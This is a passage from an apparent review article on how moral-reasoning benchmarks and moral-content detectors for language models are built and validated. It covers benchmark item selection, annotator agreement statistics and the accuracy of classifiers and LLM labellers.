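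For those two foundations, they converted each questionnaire item, such as the purity item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue," into a sentence embedding. They did the same with posts from 2025 on two Reddit advice forums and took the 50 posts closest in meaning to each item. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine between the two embeddings.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote the posts as short dilemmas, and one of the researchers discarded those that didn't concern authority or purity. The same researcher removed unclear cases from DailyDilemmas, such as whether to donate flowers to a hospital or an old-age home. The final set had 60 dilemmas about authority, 44 about purity, 43 each about fairness and loyalty, and 37 about care.

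This method can find cases that a word list would miss. In one of the authority dilemmas, a boss has deliberately left some colleagues out of an event, and an employee has to decide whether to tell them. A description of that situation need not contain the words "authority" or "obey".

But comparing texts by meaning still mostly matches them by subject, so a sentence about chastity will probably match many posts about sex, whether or not they raise a moral question. The program also returns 50 posts even if few are relevant, so if only 20 posts in the whole collection concern an item, precision for that item can't exceed 40%.

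The rewriting step can hide these errors. Jung and colleagues told GPT-4o that each post was related to the foundation and asked it to produce a dilemma. GPT-4o could therefore make a post with no moral question look like a moral dilemma, and the only later check on the post's relevance was one researcher's reading. One of the remaining purity dilemmas is about a family friend who refuses to shower regularly and smells strongly. Jung and colleagues counted advice to confront her as support for purity, though many people would see the dilemma as a question of tact.

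The study's main result was that questionnaire scores for the foundations had negative or weak positive correlations with the advice across 16 models. Jung and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire doesn't reflect how models behave. They may be right, but if some of the purity dilemmas aren't really about purity, the choice of dilemmas could explain part of the mismatch.

### An audit of ETHICS

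In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, checked whether the items in ETHICS test what their headings suggest. They examined and relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics parts.

In the utilitarianism sample, they disagreed with the workers' ranking in 19% of the pairs and thought that 17% of the prompts needed more context. In the deontology sample, 8% needed more context, and 18% didn't test ethical reasoning because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible. They reported no overall share of faulty prompts and no figure for virtue ethics. Depending on how much these faults overlap, between 19% and 36% of the utilitarianism sample and between 18% and 26% of the deontology sample are faulty. Each sample had 100 prompts, so the individual percentages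 have a margin of error of about five to eight points.

The prompts about physical impossibility are the clearest failures of selection. In an invented example, someone who is asked to feed a cat replies, "But the cat is bigger than the house." A model can reject this excuse without knowing anything about duties. The disagreements over ranking are weaker evidence. Philosophers have no special knowledge of which experiences a typical person finds pleasant, though Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin considered their labels more expert than the workers'.

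More generally, they argue that an item about a topic associated with a theory does not necessarily test the theory. They give the example of rule utilitarianism, which holds that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Rule utilitarians and deontologists both care about rules, but choose them for different reasons. To distinguish the two, an item would have to require a reason for the rule or describe a case in which the theories lead to different actions.

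The dog-walking item does neither. A deontologist and a rule utilitarian could both accept that a recent walk is a good excuse and that the neighbours' habits are not. The utilitarianism items have a similar problem, since supporters of any moral theory can agree that a sour apple is better than a detergent pod. These items compare how pleasant two situations are for one person, whereas utilitarianism is about the well-being of everyone affected, and many utilitarians don't think well-being consists only of pleasure.

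Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They wanted to test whether models know the morally relevant factors that each theory emphasises, which is a weaker aim than testing whether models follow the theory. Given that aim, the dog-walking item is a fair test of knowledge about obligations. But a high score in the deontology part would then not show that a model reasons like a deontologist, although readers could easily infer that from the heading.

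### What gets in and what stays out

Forum posts include a lot of etiquette. *Scruples* also has pairs of actions taken from the anecdotes, and workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. In one of the anecdotes, the writer shuts the door on a salesperson, and all seven voters thought the salesperson was in the wrong.

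A judgement about rudeness arguably has moral content, so these items aren't necessarily false positives. Lourie and colleagues wanted to study a community's norms, so etiquette belongs in their dataset. They acknowledged that norms differ in importance, since saying "thank you" is good but not harming others is imperative. Turiel would have classified many of these norms as conventions. Prudential items, such as the wolf's lesson and the sour apple, are harder to count as moral under any definition that requires a judgement of right and wrong.

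A large share of minor items can make an average score misleading. If 80% of a benchmark's items concern manners and 20% concern serious harm, a model that gets 95% of the first group right and 50% of the second will score 86% overall. One use for labels like those of Forbes and colleagues is to score the two groups separately, which would reveal the model's weakness on serious harm.

The omissions are harder to fix, because users don't always notice when a request raises a moral question. People usually post on "Am I the Asshole" because they already suspect that somebody did something wrong. But a manager who asks a chatbot for a work schedule may not notice that the request gives the newest nurse every night shift, and a programmer may ask for code that ranks job applicants by postcode without thinking about who will lose out. These requests are about scheduling and code, so a researcher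 who searches moral forums or works through a list of ethical theories is unlikely to find them.

Some benchmarks include work or medicine. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and one of the studies used eight vignettes about medical ethics. But those vignettes were chosen because they were about ethics. Such a set would probably not include an ordinary request to summarise a patient's notes, even if the details contained a moral problem.

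Most papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used prepared cases. Of the papers surveyed, 37 (54%) used artificial dilemmas, such as trolley problems, and 24 (35%) used staged everyday scenarios. Only 14 (20%) used cases found in real-world sources, and some papers used more than one kind. The papers' sources included psychological questionnaires, online forums (particularly "Am I the Asshole"), philosophical thought experiments, paid workers and language models.

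In 49 papers (71%), the researchers organised their items by an explicit ethical or conceptual framework, most often moral foundations theory (nine papers). Another 14 papers had no framework. Almost all the frameworks came from Western philosophy and psychology, so adding more theories from the same tradition might do little to widen the range of cases. Snoswell and colleagues' larger complaint is that nearly all the scenarios highlight the moral features in advance.

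These percentages count papers, not items. Snoswell and colleagues searched for terms such as "Moral Competence" and "Moral Reasoning", then followed citations until they found nothing new. This search could easily have missed papers about medical or coding assistants that dealt with moral problems under another name, so the survey could understate how often researchers test such tasks.

### The case for a fixed list

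Readers can see what is on a fixed list of topics and object to it, for example by pointing out that Gert's two headings don't obviously cover purity. Jung and colleagues could tell that DailyDilemmas had too few cases about authority and purity because its dilemmas carried labels for values and theories. Gaps in a word filter are harder to find because someone has to read the rejected texts.

However, the list shows coverage only by heading. "Do not harm" could include a thousand scenarios about road accidents and none about workplaces. To judge coverage properly, a reader would also need to know how many scenarios of each kind appear under each heading.

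A fixed set of items also makes scores comparable, because every model answers the same questions. If each model were instead tested on its own conversations with users, one could score higher because its questions were easier.

Scores on different parts of a benchmark are less easy to compare. ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best average on the regular test set in the original ETHICS experiments, scored 59.9% on justice and 81.9% on utilitarianism. It looks much worse at justice, but a model gets credit there only if it answers every item in a related group correctly. Guessing would earn 6.3% on justice and 50% on utilitarianism. One way to correct for this is to calculate how far a model has moved from guessing towards a perfect score:

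corrected score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

The corrected scores are about 57% for justice and 64% for utilitarianism, so the gap shrinks from 22 points to about 7.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make the stronger claim that nobody can benchmark ethics at all. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have any. Votes don't solve the problem, because they show what people think rather than what is right. Even if there are moral facts, they argue, no dataset can cover all the rare situations in which a mistake might do serious harm. This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof that a model is ethical. But Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only that their dataset tests whether models can predict widespread moral judgements, which is possible whether or not those judgements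 are true. The argument also has little bearing on selection, since people can recognise a question as moral without knowing the answer. Snoswell and colleagues agree that moral ground truth is mostly unattainable, but they would still test whether reasonable people could accept a model's verdicts, and whether the model gives good reasons and applies them consistently. MoReBench, which scores the reasoning in a model's answer, is closer to this approach than a test of verdicts alone. Adding topics to a fixed test can reduce the problem of rare situations but not eliminate it.

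## Selection by annotators' judgement

Annotators can read a text and decide whether it is about right and wrong, a judgement that moral words and topics only approximate. Researchers use annotators' labels both to train classifiers and to check how well a dictionary or classifier works. If annotators overlook some kind of moral text, a classifier trained on their labels will probably overlook it too, and checking it against their labels won't reveal the problem.

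Three collections of social media posts show the main choices in labelling moral content by hand. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets for *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020). The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has 16,123 comments. Cao, Hu and colleagues collected 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024). At least three people labelled each text, using categories from moral foundations theory. People wrote these texts, but researchers who want labels for chatbot replies face the same choices.

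### What reaches the annotators

Moral talk is too rare for annotators to find much of it by reading at random. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), 542 people in the United States carried a device that recorded short snippets of sound as they went about their days. Annotators read all 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in 4.7% of them. Online participants had estimated that about 21.5% of their own conversations touched on morality.

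The makers of the three corpora therefore looked first for texts likely to have moral content. Hoover and colleagues chose seven subjects that they expected to involve moral concerns, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Random samples would still have contained too few moral tweets, so they scored the tweets with DDR, which measures how close a text is to a few moral seed words. For each subject, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of ten virtues and vices, and another 500 with scores around zero. Before removing duplicates, they had thus selected ten of every eleven tweets for their similarity to moral words. Trager and colleagues used a word-based score to select half of the Reddit corpus, while Cao and colleagues selected Weibo posts by topics such as animal protection, real estate and the Hangzhou Asian Games.

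The share of posts labelled non-moral depended heavily on the topic. By majority vote, it was 19% for the Hurricane Sandy tweets and 90% for a set of tweets originally gathered for research on hate speech. On Weibo, it ranged from 18% for posts about the Asian Games to 70% for posts about people's livelihoods.

As with dictionaries, annotators can't add moral texts that the first selection missed. A tweet about a broken promise to a sister would probably be missing from the Twitter corpus, because it concerns none of the seven subjects and can be written without moral vocabulary.

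Prior selection also raises the base rate, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be in ordinary use. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 87% on the Weibo posts, about 45% of which were moral, but only 28% on everyday talk.

### Instructions and labels

Hoover and colleagues instruct each annotator to decide first whether a text seems to have moral content. If not, the annotator labels it "non-moral" and goes on to the next text. Otherwise the annotator picks the foundation that fits best, chooses its virtue or vice side, and adds any other foundations that apply.

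The instructions also list anchor words, such as "duty", "law" and "order" for authority, and "family" and "support" for loyalty. An annotator who relies on these words is applying a small moral dictionary by hand, so the annotators' judgement is less independent of vocabulary than it might appear.

Some moral texts don't clearly belong to any foundation. Hoover and colleagues discuss a post calling everything that is happening with abortion "reprehensible". The post is clearly moral, but a secular liberal might mean that women's rights are under attack (fairness), while a conservative Christian might mean that abortion is a desecration (purity). The Twitter instructions have no separate label for such a text, so the annotator has to guess a foundation or call the post non-moral. Reddit annotators could choose "thin morality" instead. Atari and colleagues also used this label, which accounted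 for about a sixth of the moral snippets they found.

A text can also be moral by implication. The Reddit corpus records whether a comment's morality is implicit or explicit. Hoover and colleagues use similar terms for two ways of reading, with explicit coding based on the literal words and implicit coding on guesses about what the writer meant. They give the example of someone who vows to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute. A literal reader would find harm, although the writer is expressing affection. But annotators who guess freely may attribute their own moral concerns to the writer. Hoover and colleagues therefore told their annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and to make only inferences they could strongly defend.

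This advice makes labels more consistent but could lower recall. An annotator following it might label the airport reply non-moral because the chatbot never says that breaking the promise would be wrong. The risk may be greater on Weibo, since Cao and colleagues argue that moral sentiment is often less direct in Chinese than in English and that strict moderation makes Weibo users more guarded.

### How much annotators agree

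Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random, with each annotator using each label as often as they actually did. When moral texts are rare, annotators label nearly everything non-moral, so they would agree most of the time even if they labelled at random. That leaves little room to do better than chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

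Hoover and colleagues therefore also reported the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With two possible labels, it is

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The table shows three invented pairs of annotators, each of whom labels 1,000 texts and disagrees about 40.

| | Moral label common | Moral label rare | Moral label rare, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts each annotator calls moral | 500 | 30 | 20 |
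| Texts both call moral | 480 | 10 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 94% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

PABAK is the same for all three pairs, including the one that never agrees that a text is moral. It avoids penalising annotators for the rarity of a label, but a high value may only mean that they agree about the many texts to which the label obviously doesn't apply. For selecting moral texts, it would be more useful to know how often a second annotator confirms a moral label. In the middle column, that happens for only 10 of 30 texts.

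The Twitter corpus has real examples of this pattern. Only 6 of the 4,961 hate speech tweets received the purity label by majority vote, and agreement on that label had a kappa of 0.10 but a PABAK of 0.98. Across the seven subjects, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 for purity, from 0.18 to 0.46 for harm and from 0.11 to 0.64 for loyalty. Hoover and colleagues concluded from the PABAK values that agreement on each virtue and vice was reasonably high.

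Rarity doesn't explain all of the low figures. For the "non-moral" label, kappa ranged from 0.02 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.57 for tweets about the Baltimore protests. The label was common among the All Lives Matter tweets (39% by majority vote), but PABAK was only 0.16. Two annotators therefore agreed on whether a tweet was non-moral about 58% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

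For everyday talk, Atari and colleagues reported a PABAK of 0.80 for the moral/non-moral decision and between 0.94 and 1.00 for the individual virtues and vices. They describe the overall figure as high compared with earlier work. But two people who each called a random 4.7% of the snippets moral, matching the final share, would have a PABAK of 0.82. The comparison is inexact because individual annotators probably used the label more often than that, which would lower chance agreement. Still, the PABAK alone is weak evidence that the annotators recognised the same moral talk.

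Kappa for Weibo posts ranged from 0.45 for those about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for those about animal protection. Cao and colleagues' annotators discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. If the figures include labels changed in those discussions, they overstate how much the annotators would have agreed working alone.

### How votes become a dataset

Combining several annotators' answers into one label involves a trade-off between recall and false positives. Suppose that each annotator flags a moral text with a probability of 0.6 and a non-moral text with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. If a text counts as moral when either of two annotators flags it, then

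recall = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

false positive rate = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

If both annotators must flag a text, recall is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the false positive rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The table shows the results of these rules, and of a majority vote of three, for 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain moral content.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Texts selected | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
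| Either of two | 84% | 19% | 255 | 33% | 47% |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 45 | 80% | 50% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% | 90 | 72% | 68% |

For pairs of annotators, the "either" rule selects nearly six times as many texts as the "both" rule, but their F1 is almost the same. The "either" rule, which the Moral Integrity Corpus used, suits a search for anything that somebody might consider moral. The "both" rule suits a researcher who wants few false positives and can accept missing most of the moral texts. Adding a third annotator improves F1 far more than switching between these rules.

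Real annotators are not independent, because they have often had the same training and a subtle text is hard for all of them. Suppose that half of the moral texts are obvious and each annotator flags them with a probability of 0.9, while the other half are subtle and are flagged with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the "either" rule now has a recall of 75% instead of 84%, and the "both" rule has 45% instead of 36%. The "both" rule also skews the selection towards obvious texts, since it selects 81% of them and only 9% of the subtle ones.

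In the Twitter corpus, a label counted if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, so a tie was enough. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, and ties decided 61% of the moral labels on tweets with an even number of annotators. A rule requiring more than half would have removed about 1,800 of the 3,382 moral labels in that part of the corpus.

*Moral Association Graph*, a study of automated moral inference, used a much stricter rule on the same corpus. The study kept a tweet as non-moral only if every annotator had labelled it non-moral, and as moral only if none had. This left 9,759 moral and 2,651 non-moral tweets, well under half of the corpus. Non-moral tweets made up 21% of this set, compared with about 47% of the whole corpus under Hoover and colleagues' rule. The discarded tweets were the ones people found hard to classify, so a detector will probably score higher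 on the remaining set than on the full corpus.

### Whether disagreement is error

Researchers often treat disagreement between annotators as a fault to correct through better training, clearer instructions or discussion. This is reasonable because some annotators misread a joke or forget a rule, and a classifier that has to give one answer per text needs a consistent standard. Cao and colleagues had their three annotators settle disagreements and keep only the most significant label for each post.

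Hoover and colleagues also trained their annotators and discussed early disagreements with them, sometimes changing labels as a result. But they warn against using training to the point of "fabricating agreement". In their view, moral sentiment is subjective, so researchers can't check a label against an independent answer. The nearest substitute is consensus among some group of people. If trained annotators can't agree that a tweet is about purity, its link to purity may be weak, or only some people may see one. Training the annotators until they agree would hide this.

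They also found that their annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a foundation was present, but much less on which was dominant. This is a reason to doubt Cao and colleagues' practice of keeping one label per post. A researcher who only wants to separate moral from non-moral posts can ignore the problem, because a post labelled care instead of fairness still counts as moral.

Disagreements between annotators should be easier to predict if they come from stable differences than if they come from pure carelessness. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used the Twitter corpus to test whether a model could learn which annotator would choose which label. They trained BERT, an older language model that converts a tweet into a list of numbers, to predict whether a foundation's virtue, its vice or neither was present. They then added a layer with separate settings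 for each annotator.

For each annotator, the simpler version of this layer raises or lowers the score of each of the three answers by a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators (Hoover and colleagues report 13), so the layer adds only 69 numbers. The more flexible version gives each annotator a separate set of weights for turning the features of a tweet into scores. It can learn, for example, that one person sees authority in tweets about the police and another doesn't. Ren and colleagues put all labels for a tweet in either the training data or the test data, so the model couldn't copy one annotator's answer to predict another's.

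The measure of performance was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Across the five foundations, it was 62.6 without the annotator layer, 66.8 with the simpler version and 72.8 with the flexible one. Purity improved most, from 56.3 to 72.9. The gains from the annotator layer indicate that much of the disagreement in the corpus is systematic.

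An annotator's judgements can be predictable without being legitimate, because someone who consistently misunderstood the instructions would be just as predictable as someone with unusual values. Some of the improvement may also come from differences in how readily people use a label. The simpler version performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the fixed adjustments it had learned with how often each annotator used each label. But an overall tendency to see morality everywhere can't be the whole explanation, because two annotators with similar habits for care had opposite ones for fairness.

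The improvement also didn't carry over to predicting the group's answer. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with the aggregated labels, the simpler version performed about as well as ordinary BERT, and the flexible version did substantially worse. They attribute this partly to the model having to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets those annotators had never seen. As it stands, the model would offer little to a researcher who needs one yes-or-no decision per text, but it would be more useful to one who wants to know which texts a particular annotator would flag.

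### Whose judgement counts

If the best available standard is consensus within a group, it matters who is in the group. Hoover and colleagues' 13 annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. On a questionnaire about their own moral values, scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. Cao and colleagues relied on three undergraduates.

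People who care little about purity may be slower to notice appeals to it. Hoover and colleagues suspected that annotators' values and politics affect their labels. They collected data on both so that others could investigate, but had not yet fully incorporated it into their own work. Ren and colleagues couldn't obtain this data, so they couldn't check whether the patterns their model had learned matched anyone's politics or values. The low agreement on purity is consistent with annotators' values or politics affecting their labels, but it could also come from the label's rarity or from unclear instructions.

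Recruiting a more varied group might help, but demographic balance alone may not be enough, because two students of the same age and background can still disagree about what counts as a moral matter. Ren and colleagues cite research on other subjective labelling tasks in which models improved mainly by learning individual annotators' behaviour, not patterns shared by a demographic group.

Researchers can also use crowd workers instead of a few trained students. For *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, 300 people recruited online each judged 40 utterances from conversations between children and adults. They first decided whether an utterance was spoken in a moral context, then which foundations it expressed. The 1,371 utterances received nearly nine judgements each on average. With that many judgements, researchers can tell whether a text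 divides people or one person made a mistake, which is hard with only three. But crowd workers usually get less training, so more of their disagreement may come from misunderstanding the categories.

Experts know the categories better, and benchmarks that score moral reasoning sometimes have experts write the criteria. But the eMFD's makers objected that specialists may not know what strikes ordinary readers as moral. Doctors' labels would be valuable for testing whether a chatbot recognises a breach of medical confidentiality. A broad sample of the public would be more suitable for finding out which replies the public would consider moral.

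Adding annotators from the same culture won't reveal moral content that people in that culture overlook. If a chatbot tells a widow that the fish curry is a good choice for dinner, a hundred annotators in Chicago might all label the reply non-moral, but some of the Hindu participants in Shweder's research would probably have seen it as advice to do something seriously wrong.

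## Trained classifiers and language models as detectors

Annotators can label thousands of texts, but not the millions of replies that chatbots produce, so researchers train a classifier on the annotators' labels or ask a general-purpose language model to do the labelling. Both kinds of detector use context, so they may catch the airport reply and ignore the card game's points of Virtue.

### From labelled text to a score

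Most trained detectors start as a language model that has already learned general patterns of English. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labeled texts. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to detect moral foundations.

Their detector, Mformer, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a marker at the start. RoBERTa represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and its 12 layers repeatedly adjust each list in light of the other tokens. "Duty" therefore ends up with different numbers in "import duty" and "your duty to your sister". The list for the start marker serves as a summary of the whole text. A small final network turns this summary into two numbers, a for "foundation present" and b for "foundation absent", and then into a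 probability:

p(present) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the probability is 73%. A researcher would count the foundation as present with a threshold of 50% but not with a threshold of 80%. During training, a program compares the probability with the annotators' label and slightly changes the model's settings to bring the probability closer to the label.

Mformer consists of five of these classifiers, one for each foundation. None of them detects whether a text has moral content in general. A researcher can count a text as moral if at least one of the five scores passes the threshold, but then a false positive from any one classifier is enough to mislabel a non-moral text.

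### Mformer and MoralBERT

Nguyen and colleagues combined the Twitter and Reddit corpora with sentences from the news articles behind the eMFD, a total of 87,135 texts, and held back a tenth for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random text with the foundation higher than a random text without it, so guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the foundation. A simpler classifier that used sentence embeddings reached 0.76 to 0.81, while similarity to a few moral seed words reached only 0.51 to 0.59. The MFD, the MFD2.0 and the eMFD scored between those two methods.

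Mformer also outperformed the dictionaries on most material outside its training data. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from debate websites and 0.70 to 0.80 on the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, where the dictionaries were often barely better than chance. It was lower, at 0.65 to 0.75, on the rules that annotators wrote about chatbot replies for the Moral Integrity Corpus. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this drop to faulty labels. One rule, "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war", had no fairness label, so Mformer's high fairness score for that rule lowered its AUC.

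A classifier with an AUC of 0.85 can still have low precision. If the scores of texts with and without a moral foundation follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives a recall of 80% would also flag about 27% of the texts without the foundation. If only one text in ten has the foundation, precision would be about 25%.

The choice of detector can change a study's findings, as with the party manifestos. An earlier study used the MFD2.0 on posts about family and marriage from "Am I the Asshole", and every foundation except fairness looked prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty looked prominent.

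MoralBERT is a similar set of classifiers, with a separate one for each virtue and vice. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (*MoralBERT*, 2024) trained it on tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts about vaccination. They compared it with MoralStrength, a moral dictionary that extends the MFD, and with OpenAI's GPT-4, which received only instructions. To see how MoralBERT handled an unfamiliar platform, they retrained it without the Facebook posts and then tested it on those posts. The table shows F1 averaged over ten virtues and vices.

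| Detector | Platforms in the training data | Facebook, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| MoralStrength dictionary | 26% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 31% | 25% |
| MoralBERT | 45% | 22% |
| MoralBERT with adversarial training | 48% | 24% |

Adversarial training is meant to stop the classifier from relying on patterns specific to a single platform. A second output predicts where each text came from, and training changes the text's representation so that this prediction fails. Adversarial training raised F1 by only two or three points.

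On Facebook, MoralBERT's F1 fell by half, and it no longer outperformed GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 also fell, by about a fifth, even though it hadn't been trained on any of the three collections, so the Facebook posts were probably harder to label. Their annotators had a kappa of only 0.32. MoralBERT's larger drop suggests that much of it came from the change of platform. Preniqi and colleagues didn't test the dictionary separately on the Facebook posts, so their results can't show whether MoralBERT still outperforms word lists on a new platform.

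### Words that work in one domain

A classifier may do worse on new material because it relied on words that signal morality only in its training data. To examine this, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, developed Tomea, a method that compares the words a classifier relies on in different domains. The domains in their study were the seven subjects of the Twitter corpus.

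Tomea uses Shapley values, which divide a classifier's score among the words of a text. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding that word, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text a care score of 0.1, "donate" alone 0.5, "today" alone 0.2 and "donate today" 0.8. Adding "donate" raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The value of "today" is 0.2, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.7.

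Tomea collects these values over many tweets and uses them to build a moral dictionary for each domain, based on the classifier's behaviour. The word "donate" might be a strong sign of care in tweets about a hurricane, but only a sign of a campaign asking for money in tweets about an election. A classifier trained only on the hurricane tweets would then mistake the campaign's request for care, as a word list would.

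Liscio and colleagues used a crowd study and cross-domain classifier tests to check Tomea's comparisons. Preniqi and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a classifier predicts moral values less well the further a new domain is from its training domain. They also cite research in which a classifier trained on the Twitter corpus performed much worse on news articles than on tweets about COVID-19 vaccination.

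Datasets differ in vocabulary, and *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) points out that they also differ in who labelled them, what instructions the annotators had and how common each label is. A classifier that learns one dataset's labelling patterns may therefore score low on another, even when its answers are reasonable.

### Asking a language model

A researcher can avoid training on moral labels by describing the task to a language model in a prompt. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, prompted Davinci, a version of GPT-3, to classify whether a Reddit comment conveyed moral content and, if so, which foundations it reflected. They also tried a much smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of estimating whether one statement follows from another. This model estimated how likely it was that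 each comment implied statements such as "This text conveys the moral values of fairness". If no statement scored above 50%, they classified the comment as non-moral.

For comparison, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on each of the Reddit corpus's three parts (US politics, French politics and everyday life) and tested it across them. They reported that these classifiers were remarkably effective in this setting, and that the small inference model was competitive with Davinci. However, the three parts come from one website and one annotation project, so the change of domain is milder than in MoralBERT's test on Facebook.

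Larger models had overtaken the inference model by the time of *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025), which compared six language models on 5,594 Reddit comments and scored the moral/non-moral decision separately from the choice of foundation. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 81% at recognising moral comments, which is all a filter has to do, and 55% at identifying the foundation. However, the comments were easier than usual because Bulla and colleagues had dropped those on French politics, where annotators agreed too little, and any that had received both moral and non-moral labels.

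GPT-4 was better at telling moral comments from non-moral ones when it made that decision before naming any foundations. Its accuracy was 73% when it had to do both at once, and 86% when it named foundations only after deciding that a comment was moral. With the combined prompt, GPT-4 apparently found almost every moral comment, but only about 57% of the comments it flagged were moral. (The published table gives these figures the other way round, as 99% precision and 57% recall. That would fit GPT-4's accuracy only if about 63% of the comments were moral, while the results for other models imply about 36%.) Giving a model a list of foundations to choose from may encourage it to find one.

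### Whether models notice more than people

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) made the largest comparison between language models and human annotators. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and the news passages used for the eMFD. These collections contain more than 100,000 texts, with over 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. Each model had to mark every foundation as present or absent.

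Skorski and Landowska concluded that the models miss much less moral content than people do. Averaged over the foundations and collections, the models had a false negative rate of 19.4%, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators. The models' false positive rate was somewhat higher, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

To calculate these rates, the study needed a correct answer for each text, which is a problem when annotators disagree. Skorski and Landowska used a Bayesian method that estimates the correct answers and every annotator's error rates together. For a text with answers y_1, y_2 and so on,

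probability that the truth is k ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

Here π_k is the share of texts whose true label is k, and θ_1(k, y_1) is the probability that annotator 1 answers y_1 when the true label is k. The answers of more reliable annotators therefore count for more.

Suppose that 20% of texts express care, and that two annotators each have a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The first flags a text and the second doesn't. The probability that a text expresses care and receives these two labels is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.050, and the probability that it doesn't express care and receives them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038. Given the labels, the probability that the text expresses care is therefore 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.038), or 57%.

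The study entered each language model into this calculation as an additional annotator, so the model helped to determine the answers used to score it. Suppose a model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 16% also labels the text in the example. The probability of care rises to 87% if the model flags the text and falls to 24% if it doesn't, so the estimated truth matches the model's label either way. This effect tends to favour the models. It should be strongest for the news passages, which had fewer than 1.4 human annotations each on average, and may be small where many people labelled each text.

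The difference in false positives is also larger for some texts than on average. For the Reddit comments, Claude's false positive rate averaged 18% across the five foundations, three times the human rate of 6%. Its recall was 90%, compared with 50% for people. If 10% of comments express a given foundation, Claude's precision would be about 36% and a typical annotator's about 49%. Claude would work well for a first pass, but its selections would need checking.

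The models' advantage mostly disappears when the task is to detect whether a text has any moral content. Skorski and Landowska report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of negative texts that a detector correctly rejects. On the Reddit comments, Claude scored 74%, DeepSeek 68% and Llama 62%, against a human average of 75%. On Twitter, two models scored slightly above the human average of 72% and one scored below it. The models did far better than people on the news passages, but Skorski and Landowska warn that balanced accuracy is unreliable there because the news data contain only positive labels.

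False positives that add up across foundations could explain this result. If Claude's errors on the Reddit comments were independent and as common in non-moral comments as in the rest, a non-moral comment would have a 63% chance of being labeled with at least one foundation. Real errors overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. But asking five questions about a text gives a model more chances to find something moral in it, and the prompt had no separate question about whether the text was moral.

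Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review a selection of posts in which the models found substantially more moral content than the annotators did. The expert sided with the models in most cases, which is evidence that people miss moral content. In one convincing example from the paper, no annotator had found moral language in a comment that called a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude labelled the comment as moral but marked all five foundations. Its explanation for including sanctity was that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred, which it does not.

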